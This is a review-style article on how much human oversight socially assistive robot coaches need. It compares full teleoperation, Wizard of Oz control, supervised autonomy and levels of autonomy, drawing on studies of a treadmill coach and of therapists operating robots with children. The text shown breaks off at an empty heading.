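# Supervised autonomy and teleoperation in socially assistive robots: how much human oversight robot coaches need

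## What socially assistive robots do and how a person can control them

A socially assistive robot helps people through speech, gesture and feedback. It might remind a stroke patient to use a weak arm, drill a child in spelling, or encourage a runner through the last five minutes of a session. Other assistive robots give physical help. They include powered wheelchairs, arms that fetch and hold things, and machines that move a patient's limb through an exercise. *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) made this distinction and placed the new field at the overlap of two older ones, assistive robotics, which aids users, and socially interactive robotics, which engages people for the sake of the interaction itself. A robot coach therefore has to engage the user and also produce a benefit, such as better fitness. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and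 Bruno, 2025) still uses essentially this definition.

Stroke rehabilitation shows why a robot that doesn't touch the patient can be useful. In one established treatment, the patient wears a mitt over the good hand and works the weak arm for up to six hours a day, while a therapist encourages and corrects without touching. Few clinics can spare a therapist for that long. In *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation*, Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues (2007) built a wheeled robot to do some of the encouraging, and argued that avoiding contact removes most of the safety concern. That may be true, but a robot can still do harm by what it says, for example by telling an exhausted person to run faster.

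### An exercise coach, step by step

*In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot coach used in a university gym. The study is a good recurring example because people controlled the same robot in several ways. The robot was a Pepper, a child-sized humanoid on wheels. It stood by a treadmill and led users through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that takes beginners from short runs broken up by walks to 30 minutes of continuous running. The programme has three sessions a week for nine weeks. A fitness instructor stood nearby with a tablet.

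Roboticists usually split what such a machine does into sensing, deciding and acting.

The runner wore a heart-rate strap, and a camera read the speed off the treadmill's display. From time to time the robot asked how the runner felt, and the runner tapped an icon for good, OK or not great. The software also stored facts that did not change during a run, such as answers to a personality questionnaire, and tracked the runner's progress through the session and the programme. Facial-expression tracking was dropped after it began to fail at higher running speeds, probably because the treadmill shook the camera.

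A robot may sense much less than a person in the room can see. The instructor's tablet showed heart rate in beats per minute, but the software that chose actions received heart rate divided by twice the runner's resting rate, capped at 1. For someone with a resting rate of 65, every reading above 130 became 1, so the software could not distinguish 140 from 180. The stroke robot measured the angle of the patient's arm but could not detect whether the hand held anything. One patient enjoyed tricking it by lifting an empty hand instead of shelving magazines, so Matarić and colleagues resorted to counting the magazines.

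The programme's timetable fixed when the treadmill coach announced a run or a walk. Everything else was a matter of judgement: whether to praise, joke, sympathise, mention the time left, ask how the runner felt, lean closer, or tell the runner to speed up or slow down. Each action, including the fixed announcements, also had a style (positive, challenging, sympathetic or neutral). The instructor regarded some actions as risky, because a joke at the wrong moment could spoil the session and a badly timed call to speed up could be unsafe. When he helped to write a simpler, rule-based version of the coach, he left out jokes and calls to speed up because he could not state a general condition under which they were right.

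Carrying out the chosen action was comparatively easy. The software looked up the phrases stored for that action and style, had the robot say the next one this runner had not yet heard, and set its eye colour to match.

A person can take over any of these three steps, or check any of them, and the arrangements below differ mainly in which.

### Teleoperation, the Wizard of Oz and supervision

Remote control is much older than social robots. Around 1945, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed chamber handle radioactive material inside it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan later defined this sort of teleoperation as "direct and continuous control", and *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, by Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, starts from that definition. The definition doesn't fit a coaching robot well, because a humanoid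 has too many joints for an operator to steer them all while also holding a conversation. The operator of a social robot normally presses a button for an action such as "praise" and leaves the speech and arm movements to software. Full teleoperation of a robot coach therefore means that the operator chooses every meaningful action, even if the robot works out how to carry it out.

The Wizard of Oz method applies the same idea to research. An operator, usually hidden, controls the robot, and the user may believe it is autonomous. The name, which goes back to the early 1980s according to Porcheron (2020), comes from the man behind the curtain in the story. Researchers use the method to test a machine before anyone can build it. Hata (2026), for instance, tested a conversational exercise coach this way with ten people aged 59 and above, partly to draw up recommendations for autonomous coaches.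 Maure and Bruno list long-standing complaints about the method. It deceives the user and makes the operator do the deceiving. Some critics add that such a study observes two humans interacting through a machine, which makes it poor evidence about robots. This criticism matters for research on robot coaches generally, because a session that goes well under a hidden operator is evidence of what a skilled person can do with a robot's voice and body.

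Supervised autonomy, by contrast, arose from the problem of delay. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to reach the Moon and come back, so an operator who directly steers a lunar vehicle sees the result of each movement late and has to move a little, wait, look and move again. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that he and William Ferrell showed in 1967 that what they called supervisory control could avoid this stop-and-start steering. The operator sends goals, constraints and plans. The machine carries them out using its own sensors and reports its progress and difficulties, much as a subordinate reports to a supervisor. The approach also helped when there was no delay but the machine had to react faster than a distant person could, for example to avoid dropping something.

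In Sheridan's account, the subordinate machine can be nearby, so an instructor standing beside the treadmill counts as a robot coach's supervisor. One command station can also supervise many machines, which is much of the economic appeal.

In *Supervised Autonomy*, Cheng and Zelinsky (2001) used the phrase to name a framework that applied supervisory control to a mobile robot, which navigated rather than coached. The robot handled all the basic functions of perceiving and acting, while the person had a small set of qualitative instructions, a simple graphical interface and feedback from the robot. In work on social robots, though, the term has come to stress the operator's power to step in. The robot chooses and performs actions itself while an operator watches and can correct, stop or replace them.

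### Ten levels of autonomy

Engineers have numbered the steps between a robot that a person controls completely and one that nobody controls since Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The scale most used for robots that deal with people comes from *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), by Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers. It is based on who senses, who plans and who acts. Planning covers the step called deciding in the treadmill example.

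| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | The person does everything |
| 2 | Teleoperation | The person plans; the robot helps to carry out actions |
| 3 | Assisted teleoperation | As at level 2, but the robot steps in on its own, for example to avoid a collision |
| 4 | Batch processing | The person sets the goals and the plan; the robot carries them out |
| 5 | Decision support | Both draw up plans; the person picks one and orders the robot to act |
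| 6 | Shared control with human initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts; the person watches and may intervene |
| 7 | Shared control with robot initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts; it asks the person for help when in difficulty |
| 8 | Executive control | The person gives a broad goal; the robot does the rest |
| 9 | Supervisory control | The robot does everything; the person monitors continuously and can override |
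| 10 | Full autonomy | The robot does everything without intervention |

The treadmill coach fits at least four of these levels. In its first sessions it had no policy of its own, and the instructor picked its remarks on the tablet, which is level 2. As it learned from his choices, it began to suggest remarks that he could accept or refuse. If he did nothing, the robot went ahead, which is closest to level 6. Planning was still shared at this stage because the instructor kept starting actions himself, though one could argue for level 9 because he watched throughout.

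Winkle and colleagues did not try level 7. At that level, the same coach would run the session alone and call an instructor in from the next room if, say, the runner tapped "not great" twice in a row or their heart rate stayed high. Level 10 describes the coach towards the end of the study, when the robot carried out its own suggestions and nobody intervened. But the study employed the instructor to observe every session, and if he was ready to stop the robot, those sessions belong at level 9.

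The meaning of a level number, such as "level 6", depends on the scale. An older ten-point scale, which *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies to farm robots, also puts a form of veto at level 6, where the machine gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. But at level 4 on that scale the machine only suggests an alternative, while Beer and colleagues' level 4 is batch processing.

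A single autonomy rating also obscures differences between a robot's functions. The coach's timetable ran by itself from the start, while its jokes needed a person for weeks, so the robot was working at two levels of autonomy within the same minute. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends reporting separately what the robot can execute, what the software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who approves risky actions and stays accountable. That seems right for a coach, because knowing who decides when to tell a person to speed up is more useful than knowing how autonomous the robot is overall.

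### Four ways to oversee a coach

The levels describe a robot during a session. In practice, a gym or clinic chooses where the operator is and when they check the robot's work, and four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

- Full teleoperation: the operator chooses every meaningful action, so the robot stays silent and still unless someone is working it.
- Approve-or-veto supervision: the robot proposes each action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it in time.
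- On-call supervision: the operator attends to a robot only when it asks for help or an alarm sounds, and can do other work or watch other robots in between.
- After-session review: the robot works alone, and a person later reads its logs or summaries and changes how it will behave next time.

The first three appear on the ten-level scale. After-session review does not, because a robot under review looks the same as a level 10 robot during the session. An early example, the 2007 stroke robot, prompted and praised the patient on its own, logged the patient's arm movements, and could pass the data to rehabilitation staff, who could use it to adjust the therapy. A therapist who reads the log after a session can change later prompts but can't correct a bad one the robot has already given.

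### Measuring what oversight costs the operator

All four arrangements take someone's time and attention. Time is easy to count, but to measure attention researchers mostly use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The performance scale is reversed, with 0 for perfect and 100 for failure, so a higher number always means a heavier load.

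There are two ways to combine the ratings. In the original method the operator also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and says which of each pair mattered more to the workload. Each scale's weight *w* is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15,

where *r* is the rating. Many researchers skip the pairs and simply average the six ratings, a version known as Raw TLX.

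Weighted and unweighted scores can differ greatly. Suppose an instructor who has just run the treadmill coach by hand gives ratings of 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 65 for time pressure, 30 for performance, 55 for effort and 40 for frustration. The plain average is 45. If the instructor thinks mental demand mattered most and physical demand not at all, and so weights the ratings 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1 in the same order, the score rises to 58. Anyone comparing two studies has to know which version each used.

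There is no agreed score at which an operator is overloaded. *How High Is High?* (Grier, 2015) collected more than a thousand published scores and found a median of about 50, with the middle half between roughly 37 and 60. These figures give some sense of what is ordinary, but tasks and people vary so much that it is safest to compare two arrangements that the same operators have tried. The score is also self-reported, with operators rating afterwards how hard the work felt. An operator who stopped reading halfway through an hour of sensible suggestions might well report a light workload, and the questionnaire would not show whether they would have caught a bad suggestion.

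## Which functions robots handle alone and which people still handle

A robot coach may manage its schedule alone but still need a person to handle its humor, so the most useful evidence on autonomy is broken down by function. Maure and Bruno collected this evidence for 70 studies published between January 2019 and July 2023 at 13 conferences on robotics, computing and AI. In every study, people interacted with a physical robot that had a clear assistive purpose. About 44% of the studies concerned health, and the rest were split almost evenly between education and the workplace.

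### What counts as full autonomy

For each study, Maure and Bruno recorded whether a person, the robot system or nobody handled each of the robot's senses (vision, hearing, touch or something else, such as heart rate) and decided each kind of output (movement, speech or sound, facial expression, lights or a display). They called a robot fully autonomous if the system handled every function in use, non-autonomous if people handled every one, and semi-autonomous if each handled at least one. By these definitions, 68.6% of the studies used fully autonomous robots, 17.1% semi-autonomous ones and 14.3% non-autonomous ones.

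The rule behind the 68.6% figure counts a robot as fully autonomous if nobody has to step in during the session, even if it only recites a fixed script. The figure therefore doesn't measure how sophisticated the robots are. In one study, the robot's lines never depended on anything the user did. In another, the robot detected whether the user had answered but ignored what the answer was.

The figure also doesn't measure the share of robots that worked with no one watching. Maure and Bruno recorded a function as human if the robot relied on a person for part of it, and as the robot's if a person could take over but didn't have to. The treadmill coach would probably have qualified as fully autonomous by the end of its study, even with an instructor watching.

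The search terms also push the percentage up. A paper had to contain "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", and studies in which a hidden researcher controls the robot are less likely to mention either. Maure and Bruno acknowledge this. They took the terms from *Escaping Oz* (Clabaugh and Matarić, 2019), an earlier review of autonomous robots, because they wanted to learn how researchers achieve autonomy. They also note that a review without such a filter still found mostly autonomous robots. Autonomy therefore probably does dominate the research, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

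### Seeing, hearing, moving and speaking

The figures for single functions are more informative. All of them are percentages of the 70 studies.

| Function | Used at all | Handled by the robot | Handled by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 72.9% | 48.6% | 24.3% |
| Hearing | 45.7% | 28.6% | 17.1% |
| Touch | 52.9% | 52.9% | 0% |
| Movement | 91.4% | 67.1% | 24.3% |
| Speech and sound | 75.7% | 58.6% | 17.1% |

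Of the robots that talked or made sounds, 43% could not hear, either on their own or with a person's help. Designers often used touch instead, usually through a tablet. The treadmill coach, for example, had runners tap an icon to report how they felt. Background noise and the user's age don't affect a tap, and tapping limits users to answers the software can handle.

Maure and Bruno give several reasons for avoiding speech recognition. Noise causes errors, the software cuts people off when they pause to think, and people start talking before the robot is listening. It also works poorly with groups and with children, whose voices are scarce in its training recordings. In studies with children of about 12 and under, the robot recognized speech by itself in only 10% of cases. A person listened for it in 30%, and the remaining 60% didn't use speech input.

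Software seemed able to do the visual tasks that researchers sometimes gave to people, with comparable accuracy. Several exercise robots tracked the user's posture with a camera and gave feedback on it, and another robot adjusted the difficulty of a cardiovascular workout to the user's heart rate. Both tasks are central to coaching, and neither needed a person during the session.

Robots were fully autonomous in 83% of laboratory studies and 62% of real-world ones. The gap is wider for hearing, where, going by the published percentages, a person did the listening in two of the 11 laboratory studies that used hearing and eight of the 18 real-world ones. Maure and Bruno suggest that robots can work alone more easily in laboratories. This is plausible, but the numbers are small, and their test found no significant association between autonomy and setting (p = 0.237).

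Most of the studies (68.6%) lasted a single session. Only three ran for a month or longer, and none ran for more than a year. This is a serious gap for anyone planning a robot coach. Couch to 5K takes 27 sessions, and getting through one of them unaided doesn't show that a robot can manage the twentieth, when the novelty has worn off for the user.

The studies also provide little evidence about professional oversight. A person controlled at least part of the robot in 22 of them. The operators were researchers in nine, the users themselves in eight, and therapists, carers and other professionals in five.

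### Robots for children with cerebral palsy

Therapists are much more prominent in research on cerebral palsy, a group of lasting disorders of movement and posture that follow damage to the developing brain. Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues (2025), in *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, reviewed 20 studies published since 2015. They describe ten as therapist-led, nine as mixed, and two as fully autonomous or unspecified. These add up to 21, so one study presumably appears twice. They also rated the robots' autonomy and gave only two a high rating.

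This appears to be nearly the reverse of what Maure and Bruno found, partly because the two reviews define autonomy differently. Zhaisanbek and colleagues class robots that run pre-programmed scripts as therapist-led because such robots cannot adapt, whereas Maure and Bruno would call them fully autonomous. Both reviews include a 2021 study of a gesture game by Dennler and colleagues. Maure and Bruno mention the robot's arm gestures among those of fully autonomous robots, but Zhaisanbek and colleagues rate it semi-autonomous because researchers controlled the procedure around its automatic feedback.

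*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) distinguishes human involvement while the robot is running from involvement beforehand. A scripted robot, for example, needs no one during the session, but someone has to write every line in advance.

In the mixed studies, the therapist typically set the goals and difficulty, and the robot then led the exercises and gave feedback. With the NAOTherapist system, clinicians tailored a plan to each child and the robot ran the session from it. Even with the two highly autonomous robots, carers did some of the personalisation and progress tracking. Most systems also needed a therapist to set up, monitor or fix them. Of these jobs, only monitoring and some repairs require a person during the exercises.

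Speech is a particular obstacle for these children. Many have dysarthria, poor control of the speech muscles that makes their words hard for both people and software to understand. One of the 20 studies reduced recognition errors by training the software on dysarthric speech, but nobody had yet tested the improvement in a clinical trial.

The review describes how researchers chose to run their sessions, and only one of the 20 studies was a randomised trial, so it does not show that children do better when a therapist is in control.

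### The dispute over what to aim for

Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) reviewed five years of research on human-robot interaction and concluded that the field was overwhelmingly developing autonomous social robots without explaining why. In *Designing tools for care wizards*, Elbeleidy (2024) describes this finding more mildly, saying that a plurality of the research was on autonomous robots. The three then applied published guidelines for choosing a level of autonomy and found that the guidelines point towards teleoperation for many uses of social robots.

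The guidelines come from the same framework as the ten-level scale. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, sets out the three things designers should consider under the guidelines.

- **How critical is the task?** Automation affects how often a task fails, and even a short spell of high autonomy can leave an operator unsure of what is going on.
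- **Who is accountable?** People give more credit and blame to robots that seem autonomous, and clinical staff have been reluctant to adopt automated tools because of liability.
- **How complex are the surroundings?** An autonomous robot can cope with a complex place if it is predictable. In a highly unpredictable one, it needs at least a supervisor.

Therapy with a distressed child rates poorly on all three criteria. Mott concludes that designers of robots for work with children should treat teleoperation as a permanent solution rather than a stopgap until the software improves. She says many schools and clinics already use teleoperated robots, partly because they are cheap and sturdy. Her evidence comes largely from users of Peerbots, a non-profit that makes teleoperation software, so we can't infer from it how common teleoperation is elsewhere.

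Clabaugh and Matarić accept that Wizard of Oz control is a well-established research practice, but argue that it becomes unworkable when people need long-term support where they live or learn. Their examples are older people who want to stay in their own homes and children in special needs education. A home robot that might speak at any time between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. would need an operator for 98 hours a week, which is more than two full-time jobs for one user.

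This view goes back to the field's founding paper, in which Feil-Seifer and Matarić hoped for robots that needed no expert operator and that existing carers could start, stop and configure with little effort. Researchers who give no reason for choosing autonomy may be assuming that robots should work this way.

Much of the disagreement is about staffing. The case for teleoperation is strongest when a therapist is in the room anyway and can operate the robot, which adds work but doesn't require another hire. Opponents seem to assume that nobody is there and that an operator would be an extra hire. The two sides also appear to compare the robot with different alternatives. One hurtful remark from an unsupervised robot is a real loss if the user could have had a session with a good therapist instead, but a user who would otherwise spend the afternoon alone might reasonably put up with some clumsy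 remarks.

It is unclear from the available studies whether teleoperation becomes unworkable over time. If it does, longer studies should use robots with more autonomy, but Maure and Bruno found no significant association between autonomy and study length (p = 0.360). Only eight studies went beyond six sessions, so they could easily have missed one.

Both arguments get weaker when applied to a whole robot rather than to each of its functions. With the treadmill coach, misplaced praise does little harm, nobody needs to be held accountable for it, and a runner on a treadmill is fairly predictable. The guidelines that favour teleoperation in a therapy room would therefore allow the robot to praise people by itself. Telling a runner to speed up is riskier, so the gym would still need a person to do that, but that person would have far less to do than a full-time operator.

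Users can also control some of the robot's behavior. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, question whether people want highly autonomous robots in their homes at all, since high autonomy can make people feel less in control of their surroundings. If a runner can tell the robot coach to stop joking, the instructor doesn't have to make that decision. User control works better for matters of taste than for safety, because a runner may not notice that their heart rate is too high.

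### How language models changed hearing and speech

No robot in Maure and Bruno's sample held an open-ended conversation by itself. When users could say anything and get a sensible answer, the answer came from a person. For example, a carer talked through the robot to a child with autism. But Maure and Bruno's search ended in July 2023, too early to include most work with large language models.

*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use language models, including industrial arms as well as social robots. Spoken conversation usually runs through three programs in sequence. The first turns the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third reads the reply aloud. This automates understanding what the user said and composing an answer, two jobs that some earlier robots left to an operator.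 One three-year project with people living with dementia made this change, starting with Wizard of Oz control and later using a GPT model for the conversation.

Speech recognition has also improved. Maure and Bruno note that Whisper, a family of recognition models from OpenAI, handles children's speech much better than earlier software. On a computer with a basic graphics card, it can also respond within about a second, roughly the longest delay that people accept from a robot.

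Each program in the chain still adds delay. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models* (Fu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced all three with one model, GPT-4o-realtime, which takes in and produces sound directly. The model ran in a small knitted-looking robot called Blossom, which led 11 university students through a gratitude exercise of about 15 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the naturalness of turn-taking 5.5 on average and the robot's ability to adapt its replies 5.8. They gave a lower rating to how well its voice adapted to their own tone and emotion (4.8, not significantly above the neutral 4), and found its replies generic and repetitive.

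The turn-taking score doesn't show whether the robot could tell the end of a turn from a pause for thought, because students held down a mouse button while they spoke and released it when they had finished. Making that distinction had been one of the main problems with automated hearing, and someone out of breath on a treadmill could hardly use a button to avoid it. The complaint about generic replies may become outdated sooner, because newer models surpassed this one long ago and Fu and colleagues thought that better prompting or further training would help.

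People still oversee what robots say, but their job is shifting from choosing the words to checking them. Wang and colleagues describe studies in which an experimenter approved each generated reply before the robot spoke, and others in which a person stayed involved to handle breakdowns in conversation, inappropriate replies or cues that the model missed. *SRWToolkit* (2025) builds language models into a Wizard of Oz system, the kind of software used by hidden operators, whereas an earlier tool, WoZ4U, left the operator to control the robot by hand.

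It has also become harder to check what a robot will say in advance. An instructor could read every phrase stored in the treadmill coach and delete the bad ones before anyone used it. A language model composes its reply after the user has spoken, so a person can check the exact words only in the second or so before the robot says them, or afterwards in the transcript.

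## Full teleoperation and the work it demands

When an operator chooses everything a robot coach says, someone must write the lines beforehand, then watch the user and find the right line in time throughout the session. This replaces the work of checking the software's judgement. Most of what researchers know about teleoperation work comes from therapists and teachers in the United States who use robots with neurodivergent children, such as those with autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder or dyslexia.

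One of the programs they use is Peerbots, the free software whose users Mott studied. *Analyzing Teleoperation Interface Usage of Robots in Therapy for Children with Autism* (Elbeleidy, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) examined its use at Fine Art Miracles, a non-profit that runs programmes in schools. The organisation had worked with robots for seven years and reached more than 200 children in classrooms, but the records it supplied covered only one therapist and two groups of autistic children aged six to nine. Each group had a weekly 45-minute session for eight weeks.

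The therapist sits in a circle with the children and holds a tablet running Peerbots. The robot is either a small commercial model called Misty or a soft, doll-like machine with a touchscreen for a face. The left side of the screen lists collections of phrases, called palettes. The middle shows the phrases in the open palette as buttons, and the robot speaks a phrase as soon as the therapist presses its button. On the right, the therapist can reword that phrase or change the colour and expression of the robot's face. Controls at the bottom connect the tablet to the robot and move the robot around.

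### Writing the robot's lines

A therapist working without a robot can make up sentences as needed, but the robot can say only what somebody has typed. The palettes from Fine Art Miracles contained 512 different phrases, and the session logs contained 486. If the logs covered all 16 sessions, the robot needed about 30 new phrases for each 45-minute session.

Many of these were small variations. "Great", "good job" and "awesome" had separate buttons, and similar praise appeared several times in one palette so that some was always close to the latest question. Each child had a separate button for a greeting by name. One phrase was written with "eye" instead of "I" to suit the speech software.

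Most of what the robot said in a session was lesson material. Feedback made up 18% of the phrases written and 15% of those spoken, and a separate palette held phrases for regaining the children's attention. The therapist had also written stalling phrases, such as "Good question let me think about that", for when the six-year-olds said something unexpected.

The logs record only the robot's side of the conversation, so they can't show what the therapist was reacting to. Interviews fill some of the gap. In *Beyond the Session*, Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who had operated robots with neurodivergent children: six therapists, a teacher and two people without credentials in either field. They recruited through a collaborator who builds such robots, and 13 of the 22 people they approached did not take part, so therapists who tried a robot and gave up are probably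 under-represented.

Even these willing operators found the preparation a lot of work. One therapist typed in many colours for a game, in case a child asked for one like magenta. They also typed out two whole books so that a child could choose between them. If the child wanted a different book, the therapist said that the robot was tired and would read it next week.

Therapists tend to over-prepare even without a robot. A dance therapist in the study brings about 85 minutes of music to a session of an hour or less. With a robot, each extra phrase adds a button that the operator has to search through later. This therapist handled this by keeping separate palettes for openings, closings and changes of activity, while another operator put everything into a single palette in chronological order.

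Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2022) ran group usability tests with therapists who had never worked with robots. The therapists understood how a robot could help their clients, but they struggled with the unfamiliar connection process and with finding or creating things for the robot to say. The researchers suggested making the connection work like a phone call or a web link.

Language models have probably made the writing much quicker since then. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had ChatGPT draft a robot's side of several debates and Gemini choose facial expressions to match, then revised both by hand. A therapist could draft a palette the same way, but would still need time to choose what suits a particular child and to check for anything hurtful.

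### Running the session

Suppose the robot asks what makes a good friend, and a child answers by asking what the robot eats. While the other children wait, the therapist has to judge whether the child is curious, joking or avoiding the question, and decide whether to play along or return to the lesson. The therapist then has to look for a suitable button. If there isn't one, the therapist can type a new phrase, play a stalling phrase or answer in person.

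One interviewee in *Beyond the Session* described a lot of "scanning and searching" for the right button while trying to keep up the tempo and not miss a teachable moment. An occupational therapist said the biggest struggle was replying in time, and found it stressful to type new buttons during a conversation. Operators must also watch the battery. One had a button that made the robot say it was sleepy and needed a nap, and pressed it just before the power ran out.

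These tricks work partly because children are patient. The teacher in the study, who had more than 20 years' experience, thought the operator didn't have to be perfect because most children are forgiving. A runner on a treadmill might be just as forgiving about a late joke. But if the runner needs to slow down, a robot that says "let me think about that" doesn't help, and the instructor should tell the runner directly.

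### Notes and unpaid hours

After the children leave, therapists write notes that they, their colleagues and health insurers will later rely on. One interviewee described two-hour appointments: 90 minutes with the child and 15 minutes of paperwork at each end.

The robot's log can supply part of the record. It shows what the robot said and when, but not the child's answers or anything the therapist said directly. *Improving Teleoperation Interfaces to Support Therapists in Robot-Assisted Therapy* (Elbeleidy, 2022) proposed two additions to the software: a sidebar showing the child's goals and notes during the session, and a summary of the robot's use afterwards. Both were still designs to try out with therapists.

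In *The Invisible Labor of Authoring Dialogue for Teleoperated Socially Assistive Robots*, Elbeleidy, Reddy and Williams reexamined the same nine interviews to see who pays for the preparation. They argue that writing a robot's phrases is "invisible labor", meaning work that a job requires but employers overlook or undervalue. Therapists in the United States are often paid only for time with clients, not for time spent writing phrases.

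The argument is plausible, but the researchers inferred the lack of pay from common practice and did not measure anyone's hours. If each phrase takes 30 seconds to think of, type and put in the right place, 30 phrases take roughly 15 minutes, a third as long as the session. Learning the software takes additional time.

Sharing material helps to some extent. One operator's organisation kept lessons on a shared drive, and another operator had a system with hundreds of ready-made lessons. The operators still had to adapt these lessons, such as by adding facts about Lego for a child who loved it. Elbeleidy, Reddy and Williams recommend platforms where therapists can pay each other for material, and laws that count writing it as working time. A clinic that wants a teleoperated robot could schedule and pay for preparation without waiting for either.

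Some of the strain is emotional. *Wizard of Awwws* is about researchers who secretly operate robots in awkward or confrontational experiments. This work can upset the operators, but ethics reviews generally consider only the risk to participants. Therapy is meant to be kinder than these experiments, but an operator still has to respond through the robot to a child who may be distressed.

### Why replies are slow

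In everyday conversation, people typically pause for about a fifth of a second between turns. An operator who has to read, choose and press can't respond nearly that fast. Miniota and colleagues measured how much the control interface affects this delay. Five people with no experience operating robots each used three interfaces to talk with five users through Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. They held 75 conversations about ethical dilemmas, each lasting about five minutes.

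The first interface showed the operator video and an automatic transcript of the user's speech, and the operator pressed buttons to make the robot speak. The second added live sound. With the third, the operator wore a virtual reality headset and spoke freely, and the robot copied the operator's facial expressions and head movements.

| | Transcript and buttons | Live sound and buttons | Headset and free speech |
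|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before the robot replied | 6.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Changes of speaker in which the robot interrupted | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Operator's workload on the NASA-TLX (higher is heavier) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Operator's usability rating, out of 100 | 38 | 62 | 43 |

Most of the gain in speed came from letting the operator hear the user, which cut the average gap by four seconds. The headset cut it by a further 0.4 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users preferred the robot under headset control on almost every measure, but operators found this the most demanding way to work. One operator felt overwhelmed because "I really tried to perform". Another was more comfortable when unable to hear the user at all, but suspected that users liked the headset version better.

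The workload figures come from only five people, all with experience in performing arts such as theatre or stand-up comedy, so they are only suggestive. The lesson about sound seems more reliable. A therapist sitting in the circle already hears everything, but an operator in another building depends on a good audio link, so that should be in place before anyone buys a headset.

Even with sound, the button-pressing operators took well over a second to respond, and a second is about as long as people will accept and about what current speech software can manage. Speed is now becoming a reason to use software for routine remarks, though it used to be a reason to have a person operate the robot.

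Researchers who run Wizard of Oz studies have long complained about delays. Nine of the 20 people interviewed for *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) named delay as a problem, and it appeared to be the biggest one they faced. Adding more controls can make delays worse. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) describes an earlier robot whose interface was too cumbersome for one operator to manage, even after training. The delays were especially bad when the user said something the operator didn't expect.

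### Inconsistent operators

Two operators may respond differently to the same remark, and so may one operator at different times. In an experiment, this inconsistency confuses participants and makes the results harder to interpret. In *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, Riek (2012) reviewed 54 experiments with robots published between 2001 and 2011 to see how researchers dealt with such problems. Only 3.7% reported measuring the operator's errors, and 5.4% reported training the operator beforehand.

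These percentages mean that, for nearly all the experiments, a reader cannot tell how often operators made mistakes. Reporting may have improved since, partly because Riek proposed guidelines for it in the same review.

The gap matters because researchers often choose the method for its precision. *The Oz of Wizard* (Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, 2009) describes a study in which a robot asked people to move books and, in some cases, to throw expensive textbooks in the bin. The experimenters used a hidden operator to closely control the robot's reliability and responsiveness. That works only if the operator behaves the same way with every participant, and the study had more than 60.

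Steinfeld and colleagues also point out that such experiments don't measure the real robot's behaviour. The results may not carry over to other operators either. If one gifted instructor runs a robot coach throughout a trial, the gym's other instructors may achieve much less with it.

In therapy, some inconsistency is desirable. A therapist is supposed to treat a withdrawn child differently from a boisterous one, and the same child differently after a bad night. A clinic would want every operator to handle a smaller set of decisions the same way, such as when to stop an exercise or how to respond if a child reports being hurt. Written rules and some shared training could probably cover most of these.

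### What the operator adds

The interviewees in *Beyond the Session* put up with all this because they thought the robot was worth it. They reported that children felt safer with it than with an adult and talked more. One therapist said the robot shifted the balance of power because it was smaller and less intimidating than an adult and didn't seem to watch the child's every move. Some children stayed attached to the robot when the therapist changed. These are the impressions of people who had chosen to work with robots, and there was no comparison group.

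The strongest reason to have a therapist operate the robot is how much a therapist notices. Interviewees mentioned a flickering light that absorbed a child's attention, a quarrel with a sibling, and a move to a new foster home. One recalled a child who had become aggressive after four days of constipation. A robot's camera might detect the aggression, but the explanation came from knowing the child and talking to the family. A therapist who understands the cause can abandon the lesson.

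Operators aren't limited to the buttons during a conversation, because they can also type something new or speak directly. If the robot says something wrong, everyone knows who made it say so, and that person is there to correct it. Elbeleidy and colleagues add the political argument that teleoperation leaves decisions with trained professionals, while autonomy gives many of those decisions to robotics companies. They also note that teleoperated robots are cheaper because the operator's eyes and ears replace expensive sensors.

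Full teleoperation saves no staff time, because each robot needs its own operator. This is less of a problem with groups, where one therapist and one robot can serve a circle of children. One-to-one work, such as coaching a single runner, still takes one operator per person.

Full teleoperation is therefore worth the operator's effort when users respond to the robot in a way they wouldn't respond to the operator. The interviews suggest that this may be true of some autistic children. It is much less clear that it's true of adults in a gym, where the instructor holding the tablet could just say "keep going". Full teleoperation seems most useful there as a temporary stage, for finding out what the robot coach should say or for teaching the robot.

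### Caregivers driving a robot

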